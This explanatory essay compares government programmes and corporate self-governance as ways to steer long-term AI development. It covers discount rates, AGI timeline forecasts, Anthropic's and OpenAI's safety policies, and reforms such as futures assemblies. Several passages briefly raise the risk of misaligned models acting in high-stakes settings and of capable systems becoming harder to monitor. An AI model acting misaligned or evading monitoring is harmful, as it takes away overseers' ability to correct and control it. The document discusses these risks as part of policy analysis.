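# Government programmes and corporate self-governance as ways to steer long-term AI development

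## What short time horizons are and why they matter for AI

AI governance is the field that asks which institutions should control how people build and use artificial intelligence. One dispute in the field is about who should guide AI's long-term development. A few companies train the most capable AI models of the day (a company or project that does this is called a *frontier developer*). Their decisions may have effects long after today's officials have left office and this quarter's earnings have stopped mattering. Some people conclude that elected governments are too short-sighted to guide the technology, and that companies should do so by asking whether their plans turn out well in the long run. Others would reform governments so that they plan further ahead, have the state run AI development, or leave development with companies and put outside checks on them. Nearly everyone in the dispute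 accuses somebody of short-sightedness, but they don't all mean the same fault, and a remedy for one fault may not fix another.

### Horizons and discounting

A *time horizon* is how far ahead an actor weighs the results of its decisions. A minister who thinks about nothing beyond an election two years away has a two-year horizon.

The weight given to a result usually falls gradually the longer it is delayed. Economists describe this with a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which a delayed result loses weight. A harm of size H that arrives in t years counts today as H / (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. A harm of 100 in 30 years counts as about 41 today at a rate of 3%, and as about 6 at 10%. Two people who agree on every fact about the harm can therefore differ by a factor of seven over how much to spend on preventing it.

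Elections can also make future benefits count for less, even if nobody chooses a discount rate. Suppose a politician faces an election every four years, has a 50% chance of winning each one, and cares only about what happens while she is in office. Her chance of still being in office after three elections is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so a benefit that arrives then is worth an eighth as much to her as the same benefit today. That is equivalent to a discount rate of about 19% a year.

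*Short-termism* means giving later results less weight than the actor's own stated aims or the public interest would justify. A town is short-termist if it skips cheap repairs to a bridge every year, knowing that it will have to buy a new one. In his talk *Representing future generations*, the philosopher Tyler John describes short-termism as an unwillingness to take on short-term costs for much larger long-term gains. The term is a criticism, and heavy discounting alone doesn't justify it. If a benefit has only an even chance of arriving, it is correct to halve its value. *Pure time preference*, which means giving a result less weight merely because it comes later, is much harder to defend.

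### Why governments look only a few years ahead

According to John and MacAskill's 2021 book chapter, *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, elected officials usually work to horizons of two to five years, and official estimates of a law's cost rarely extend past a decade. The chapter sorts the causes of these short horizons into motivational, epistemic and institutional ones. In a *Summary* of the chapter, Harris explains that politicians may not care about the long term, may not know how their policies will affect it, or may be penalised for acting on it.

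Not caring about the future includes both pure time preference and ordinary loyalty. A politician's friends, family and constituents are all alive now, so favouring them means favouring the present. John and MacAskill report broad agreement that political actors are impatient in this sense, but little agreement on how impatient they are.

It is partly sensible to give an uncertain future less weight, because an expected benefit may never arrive. But people also lazily rely on the recent past. Voters can see how the economy did last year but not how it will do in ten years, so they judge by recent results, and politicians learn to deliver results that are visible before the next vote. John and MacAskill suggest that some officials may have made a similar mistake with the new coronavirus, assuming it would behave like SARS and MERS when they could have made a forecast from its own rates of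 spread and fatality.

Even a politician who understands and cares about the long term can lose her seat for a policy that burdens voters now and brings benefits only after the election. Budget rules that count only the next few years make this worse, because costs postponed beyond those years don't appear in the figures. John and MacAskill add that politicians depend on firms for money and for the health of the economy, so firms with short horizons push politicians to adopt short horizons too. Some of the impatience that people observe in government may therefore have started in business.

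The two philosophers wrote about governments, and each of their four proposed reforms aims at one or more of these causes. The classification also fits companies fairly well. An executive may not care what happens after he retires, may not know what will happen, or may expect investors to replace him if he spends this year's profit guarding against a danger twenty years away.

### Plans that stop looking best

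John and MacAskill count *time inconsistency* among the institutional causes, but it can affect even a perfectly patient actor. It arises when the plan that is best today will no longer look best to the same actor when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and one of their examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People expect that once houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. They build, and the government pays for the levees, even though its aims never changed and it foresaw the outcome.

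A *commitment device* is an arrangement that makes it hard to abandon a plan later, or penalises doing so. A law against building on the flood plain would be one, provided that the government couldn't easily repeal it. John and MacAskill argue that where such devices are weak, voters who expect a government to go back on a long-term policy, or to divert the money, oppose the policy from the start. John mentions a related problem, in which one leader sets up a policy and the next repeals it. He says that this has happened to a number of institutions that governments created for the sake of future generations.

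### Two faults that patience does not cure

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A factory that dirties a river harms the towns downstream, and the owner may ignore that harm however far ahead he plans. It is a mistake to call this short-term thinking, as people often do. To see why, take the earlier example of a harm of 100 in 30 years, and suppose that somebody could prevent it for certain by paying 5 now.

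| Who decides | What the harm counts as today | Pays 5 to prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly patient, bears all of the harm | 100 | Yes |
| Discounts at 3%, bears all of it | 41 | Yes |
| Discounts at 10%, bears all of it | 5.7 | Yes, just |
| Perfectly patient, bears 1% of it | 1 | No |
| Politician with even odds at each of seven elections, counting only harm while in office | 0.8 | No |
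| Discounts at 10%, bears 1% of it | 0.06 | No |

The impatient company prevents the harm because it would suffer all of it, while the perfectly patient company, which would suffer only a hundredth, does not, even though prevention would leave everyone together 95 better off. A frontier developer could be in the patient company's position. If its model caused a catastrophe, the developer could lose no more than everything it has, and outsiders would bear the rest of the loss. So a company that asks whether its plans turn out well in the long run also has to specify whose gains and losses it is counting.

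Slowness is a separate problem. A public agency that doesn't discount the future and answers for the entire harm would still act too late if it needed four years to write a rule and the harm arrived in three. Efforts to lengthen horizons can add to the delay. John concedes that a duty to assess each bill's effects on posterity might "slow the gears of government". Governments can also act too hastily. John and MacAskill complain that the 24-hour news cycle makes politicians respond to issues almost instantly, with no time for careful deliberation.

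Longer terms of office might help with short time horizons, but they would not speed up rule-making. They also would not make companies pay for harm to strangers, which requires liability law, taxes or regulation.

### How long is "long-term" for AI?

People disagree about when the consequences of AI will arrive, whereas they roughly agree on the timing for climate change and pensions. Much of the disagreement is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Serious forecasts of AGI or similar milestones range from next year to the second half of the century.

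The later dates in the range of forecasts come from a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them in April and May 2026 whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

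The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on the best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

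Part of the gap comes from differences in what is being forecast. The project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher could also exist well before a panel of experts agreed that something on the market met the institute's test. The wording of a question alone can move dates by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in which answers from late 2024 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts says it does not fully understand the difference.

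The rest is disagreement about evidence, and the most important new evidence came after the institute's survey. METR, a group that tests AI models, sent four researchers to the frontier developer Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues say this is the biggest single reason they changed their minds. But Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that its rival OpenAI found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that when AI does work inside the companies, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks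 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Neither end of the range of forecasts has a record good enough to justify ignoring the other. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. The institute's own survey suggests the same. Its experts expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates a lot, moving them later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher has just moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger Zvi takes short timelines seriously,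 but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it collapses when the decisive events come later.

This difference matters a lot for the dispute over short-sightedness. 2027 falls before the next American presidential election, and 2050 falls after the next six. At a 10% discount rate, a harm of 100 counts as 91 if it is one year away and as 10 if it is 24 years away. If the AI Futures Project is right, even an impatient president has reason to act, and externalities and slowness are more pressing faults than short-sightedness. Short horizons matter a great deal if the panel's median is right.

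An early event can have late consequences. Suppose a mistake next year causes one unit of damage a year for a century. The total is 100 units, but at a 10% discount rate it counts as only 10 today. "Long-term" can mean either that the decisive event is far off or that it is close but has lasting effects. A short horizon distorts decisions in both cases.

### The arrangements under comparison

A *government programme* here means public action to steer AI. Such programmes differ greatly in what they require of a state. The state can develop AI itself, with officials making the decisions that companies now make. It can regulate, leaving those decisions with companies but forbidding some and making others more expensive. Or it can create a public body to monitor the technology, which may have influence only through what it publishes.

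*Corporate self-governance* is the set of rules, ownership structures and voluntary commitments that a company uses to limit its own conduct. For example, a company might voluntarily promise not to release a model that fails a safety test. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC that also has a *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT), a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects directors to the company's board through a special share.

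Several of these arrangements rely on *insulation*, which means protecting a decision-maker from pressure by voters, ministers or investors so that it can act for the long term. An independent central bank is a public example, and Anthropic's trust applies the idea to a company. But insulation also shuts out the people who might have corrected a mistake.

Outside checks can be corporate self-governance or part of a government programme, depending on who can withdraw them. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Such access is for now left to company policy, as Mother Jones points out, so it is self-governance. If a law required the same access, it would be part of a government programme.

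## The case for companies steering AI by long-term outcomes

Some supporters of corporate self-governance think that companies should take the lead on AI and governments should follow. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for ten years, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that nobody in government could get the rules for AI right, but that industry could get them roughly right and government could then put a regulatory structure around them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a related point when the company went public in 2004. They told investors that they were keeping shares with extra votes to protect long-term projects from pressure for quarterly results.

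Neither statement mentions elections. People who study the effects of elections, such as John and MacAskill, mostly want to reform governments and don't propose that companies replace them. Anyone making the full argument, from elections to company leadership, therefore has to combine claims that different people defend.

### From elections to company leadership

The argument begins with the pressure on politicians to show results before the next election, which is especially strong for AI safety. It is hard to campaign on an accident that a safety law prevented, while the law's drawbacks, such as a delayed product or a data centre that goes to another country, are visible straight away. The next leader may also undo the policy, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

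Legislatures are also slow and lack technical knowledge. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts rules that take years to put in place with a technology that changes within months. The think tank's example is the European Union's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend.

Companies have sometimes moved much faster. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted somewhat similar standards within a few months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Schmidt recommended roughly this order of events.

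A founder who holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can also fund a project for ten years without persuading shareholders, and can cancel a launch quickly. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and Anthropic's trust are attempts to make similar long-term commitments possible without a controlling founder.

The argument is strongest if decisive events are close. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) calls it plausible that by early 2027 the company's systems could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law can't respond in time. On this view, companies will make the important decisions whether or not people think they have the right to, so it matters a great deal whether they consider the long-term outcomes of their plans.

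The two companies with the most detailed public plans both allow for a government role. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) starts from the view that AGI "must be democratically governed". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) recommends that third parties, possibly national regulators, decide whether each frontier developer's case for safety is good enough.

### Five questions for a long-term plan

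Although there is no agreed standard, a company that claims to steer AI by long-term outcomes needs at least to describe the end state it wants, including who will control the most capable systems and who will get the gains. A goal such as "We build AGI safely" specifies neither. The company also needs to lay out the steps that lead there and a way to notice early if one fails. Long plans are fragile. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 59%.

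The company also has to state what it assumes about rivals, since a plan that suits a developer with a two-year lead may be reckless for one that is level with three others. And it has to decide in advance what would make it stop. Time inconsistency is a problem here again, because by the time a worrying test result comes in, the company will have spent billions on the model, and stopping will look much less attractive than it did when the company made the plan. The company's answers also need to be checked, ideally by someone who loses nothing by rejecting them and whose rejection has some effect.

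### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI's plan centres on automating its own research. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI now says that, by its own measurements, it has the intern-level assistant, which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects to have the AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions.

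The intern is still some way from that. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly for safety, because it could also work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. For this to turn out well, alignment needs to advance before capabilities do. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume alignment will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. If capabilities keep growing, the plan leads to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.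 OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way to RSI safely, and it doubts that rapid RSI is necessarily worth pursuing. It has set a date for the automated researcher but has published none for the alignment results that would make it safe, and it has not decided how far the researcher should go in improving its successors.

Anthropic describes the future it wants more fully. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) defines success by five "pillars": researchers have solved the technical problems of AI safety, safety is a universal practice backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI makes people more prosperous, and everyone shares the benefits. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that Anthropic controls only some of these outcomes directly.

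The steps are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic revises over time. The company calls them goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. Anthropic revised the list substantially on 19 October 2026, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording and dates.

| Goal | Target date | Position after the October update |
| --- | --- | --- |
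| Find weaknesses in its bioweapons filters better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Prototype of an extremely secure research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Systematic checks that training and behaviour fit Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Open |
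| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad upgrade of internal security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's automated attacker was impressive. It matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two each time, whereas the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic was more lenient in assessing its work on the secure research environment, given that it acknowledges it did not focus on the physical controls the prototype was supposed to include.

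If a roadmap is meant to show how alignment will be achieved, the retired goal worries me more than a missed deadline would.

Anthropic has not replaced the only dated goal it had under the alignment heading. The company did keep the constitution (its published description of how Claude should behave) up to date, and it made alignment assessments routine. It also says that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and that it stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing new. The dates also fit together poorly, because the deadline for the broad security upgrade falls several months after the earliest date at which Anthropic thinks its systems might automate research.

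### Rivals and the decision to stop

Anthropic explains its stopping rule as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of the policy promised a pause regardless of what rivals did, but the current one firmly promises a delay only in particular situations.

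| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
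| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The close race is the situation that remains when none of the cases the policy lists applies. It is also the situation that people worried about competition fear most. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

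A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if one year now brings as much AI progress as two years would have before, plausibly because of automated research, and progress looks likely to accelerate further. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic very roughly estimated progress at that pace, so the company may have to apply this definition soon.

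Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is sound for one company but can still produce a bad result for all of them. Suppose that five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops alone, the total falls from 10% to 8% at best, and by less if the others speed up. Each therefore has a respectable reason to continue, and if they all do, the total stays at 10%. Anthropic's remedy is regulation that binds everyone, so its plan depends on the governments that proponents of the argument from elections dismiss.

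OpenAI says less about rivals. In *Research acceleration*, it promises to respond to any "unacceptable safety risk", by slowing or stopping if necessary, but it sets no threshold for what is unacceptable and does not say whether a rival's progress would affect that judgement. OpenAI did pause some training in the summer of 2026. Its figures show why a stopping rule has to specify what stops. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

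### Who checks the answers

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust need to approve the decision themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the report. The trust can also ask for an outside review.

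METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the low estimate largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

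Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company did not slow development broadly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered another disclosure, an eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic had first deployed in May 2025. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. That seems fair, since an outsider would probably never have found the gap.

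Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the new misalignment estimate on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but still judged the risk to be low.

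OpenAI's research plan relies on the company's own measurements, including those from an AI classifier that judges whether its agents succeeded. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI).

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six categories. Seven experts graded each company in each category against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. One category, existential safety, covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

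| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in it in the previous edition, from December 2025, so the best grade has risen by one notch. The reviewers acknowledged constructive attempts but called them "entirely inadequate". They objected that companies put much of their effort into detecting dangerous behaviour in models, which does not prevent it.

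Much of the institute's advice concerns stopping rules and who enforces them. It wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones and restore its earlier promise to pause. It wants OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

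The grades need careful interpretation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the companies. The evidence also predates OpenAI's September plan and the latest changes to Anthropic's roadmap. The panel relied largely on public documents, so a company that plans well in private would score badly. But private planning is unlikely to explain nine grades of D+ or lower, because the best-graded companies are also among the most open.

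Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five companies completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has made similar criticisms of Anthropic, listing actions he thought conflicted with its mission, including its compute deals worth $500 billion and its weaker promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot. They are evidence that the company will give up money for its aims, but not that it has a plan to achieve them.

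### Does the conclusion follow?

Companies whose decisions have lasting effects should examine how those decisions turn out, even if governments are wise and patient. The claim that companies should lead *instead* of governments requires comparing the two, and the argument from elections covers only governments.

Companies face similar pressures. Anthropic now has public shareholders watching its results, having raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, but presented the listing as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Company policy is also not obviously more stable than government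 policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP in under three years, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made it stricter, such as the one that let the trust request outside reviews. But a company that can improve its rules within a month can weaken them just as quickly. Laws that are difficult to amend have an advantage here, which the case for speed leaves out.

The argument also combines two criticisms of government, short electoral horizons and slowness, that apply most strongly on different timelines. Short horizons matter most if AGI is decades away, but then legislatures have time to act and a founder has to stay patient for decades. If AGI arrives in 2027, slowness is the more serious fault. An impatient politician would still give too little weight to AGI's lasting effects, but so would an impatient company.

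Governments can hire people with technical knowledge. Like Schmidt, the Centre for Future Generations starts from the premise that legislatures are slow and governments lack expertise, but it concludes that governments need deeper expertise and faster procedures.

An outcome that is good for a company may also be bad for everyone else. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of producing a gain of 100, of which the developer keeps 10, and a 10% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 2,000. The developer can lose no more than it owns, say 50. Its expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so it goes ahead. For everyone, including the developer, the expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110.

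Anthropic says it weighs benefits and costs from the perspective of the world at large, which would remove this problem if it did so accurately. People would still disagree about what to count. For example, some may accept a small risk of catastrophe for faster cures, while others may not. Someone who rejects a government's answer can vote against it, but has no vote on a company's answer.

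## Reforms meant to make governments plan further ahead

The case for having elected governments steer AI rests partly on the vote and partly on their power. A legislature can bind every developer in the country, including careless ones that would ignore a rival's good example, whereas a company's promises bind only that company. It can also tax dangerous activities, punish rule-breakers, and fund safety research that no company would profit from. John and MacAskill note that the world's governments spend over $25 trillion a year, and regard them as the best means of solving large coordination problems. People who find this convincing, but think politicians rarely look past the next election, want to reform governments from within so that they plan further ahead.

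There is some reason to think that democracies can become less short-sighted. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, points out that they differ widely in how much debt they build up, how much they spend on education and how well they look after their forests. They all hold elections, so elections alone can't explain these differences. Something else makes some democracies plan further ahead, and others might be able to copy it.

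The democratic argument has a gap. American elections settle who regulates American developers, but people in Kenya or Brazil can't vote in them, and neither can people not yet born, although a catastrophe could reach them all. González-Ricoy compares unborn people to an unconscious patient. Doctors may treat her without her consent if it is in her interest, and an institution might likewise act for future people who never authorised it, provided that it protects them. A company could use this argument to justify acting for the unborn, but not for living adults, who can give or refuse consent and whom a government has to face at the next election.

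### The four reforms

John and MacAskill think governments could adopt research institutes, citizens' assemblies and impact statements straight away. They present a new legislative chamber as a goal for the coming decades and centuries.

| Reform | Who sits on it | What power it has | Which causes of short-termism it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-government research institute | Researchers, ideally picked by professional associations and not by politicians | Publishes reports, and might be able to make the legislature read and answer them | Ignorance of long-term effects, and weak motivation, because voters can see what politicians knew |
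| Futures assembly | A random sample of 50 to 250 citizens, serving about two years on a legislator's salary | Gives advice that the government may ignore | Election pressure, campaign money and party conflict |
| Posterity impact statement | Nobody, since whoever proposes a law has to write one | Embarrasses the proposer, or triggers a financial penalty | Ignorance, and the lack of any cost to politicians for late harms |
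| Upper house for future generations | A random sample of citizens, some of them drawn from a pool of experts | Can block any law | Election pressure, and weak motivation, through members' pensions |

The best precedent for the research institute is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. Congress abolished it even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had rated its reports from "useful" to "very useful". One analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

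John and MacAskill cite Ireland as a precedent for the assembly. Starting in 2016, a citizens' assembly with 100 members considered abortion, climate change and several other subjects there. Its work led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. They argue that a random sample of the public has nearly as much authority as the public itself, so ignoring its advice damages a government's reputation.

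Posterity impact statements extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. A British bill that Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords would have made public bodies assess the effects of any change in spending or policy at least 25 years ahead, or publish their reasons for not doing so. John and MacAskill would set no end date and would not discount effects merely because they come later. In a strict version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium covering the expected damage from their bill, minus any expected benefits to posterity.

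Both chambers would have to pass a law, so each could block the other. The upper house has the most unusual incentives. Decades after its members left office, reviewers would assess how well they had served the future and set their pensions accordingly. In one version, the reviewers would be the upper house's members at that time, who would know that their own successors would judge them too. John and MacAskill also suggest an upper age limit, so that members live long enough to receive their pensions. They call the idea speculative.

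Others would keep elections but change who takes part. González-Ricoy discusses Andrew Dobson's proposal to reserve seats in parliament for representatives elected by environmental activists, and Juliana Bidadanure's proposal for youth quotas. He doubts that environmentalists are more patient than other citizens about subjects such as education. John concluded that giving young people more political power would do little for future generations. The most encouraging evidence he found was that a 20-year-old voter is 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote in favour of the environment.

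### Riedel's objection

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel objected that John and MacAskill had paid too little attention to how officials and interest groups would behave once the new bodies existed. This is a standard worry in public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes people in government pursue their own interests much as people in markets do. If a research institute's findings could stop a profitable project, the firms behind it would try to influence the institute. Riedel asked what would prevent that, and why universities couldn't do the same research with grants.

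He also asked what would make members of an assembly serve future citizens when nobody would check on them or penalise them for failing. He suspected that people would use impact statements to block projects they disliked for other reasons, as they already do with environmental statements. Nobody alive can check a forecast about the next century, unlike an environmental forecast, which proves right or wrong within a reasonable time.

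John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, but lack a trusted, non-partisan body to condense it. Professional associations or a lottery could pick the researchers, and frequent staff changes would make the institute harder to capture. His case for assemblies relied on the concern for the future that nearly everybody has to some degree. An assembly wouldn't strengthen that concern, but its members would be free of the campaigning and party conflict that stop politicians from acting on it. He found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer. He suggested that an independent body could write them, but remained unsure how to prevent obstruction.

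His answer about assemblies explains why their members might do better than politicians, but not why they would give much weight to people who will live centuries from now. One reader of the exchange complained that members would care mainly about the years they expected to live through. That complaint has less force for AI than for nuclear waste, because someone who is 40 today will be 64 in 2050, the median year in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey.

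Dwarkesh Patel, in *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, worries that governments will act on long-range forecasts that turn out to be wrong. In the 1970s, he says, experts commonly expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. He argues that a government institute for the long term would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, leaving poor people unable to afford heating and transport. He is guessing what a hypothetical institute would have advised, but forecasts of AGI disagree by decades, so preparing for the wrong future is a real danger. Patel also wants a single agency, rather than the courts, to enforce impact statements, because a government can dismiss an agency head who makes unreasonable judgements more easily than it can replace a whole court system.

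By 2023 John himself had become less hopeful, and he wrote in *Follow up on Institutions for Future Generations* that he had found few success stories. The measures he still favoured were mostly moderate and technocratic, such as lowering the discount rate governments use and bringing more technological expertise into government. He also thought that additional work on existential risk policy, especially on AI, would do more good than additional work on designing institutions to represent the future.

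### What happened to bodies that governments created

Several countries have set up public bodies to speak for future generations. None of the four below had the power to veto a law.

| Body | Dates | Strongest power | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 to the present | Writes parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
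| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 to 2006 | Could delay a bill while it prepared an opinion | Closed after one term |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008 to 2011 | Could suspend administrative orders and turn to the Constitutional Court | Reduced to a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | 2016 to the present | Makes recommendations that public bodies must follow or give reasons for rejecting | Still in place |

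The Finnish committee consists of 17 ordinary members of parliament from different parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts the response. It also studies new technologies. It seldom handles bills, so it is hard to name a law it changed. That has probably helped it survive, since it threatens nobody and its members are colleagues of the politicians who could abolish it.

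Israel's commission had more scope to cause friction. Its only commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could examine any bill that might harm future generations, in fields from education to science and technology. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), his most significant power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a bill. Shoham said that he rarely used this power, and then only behind the scenes, because it risked antagonising everyone. According to the commission's own account, published by the World Future Council (2016), it could also initiate bills.

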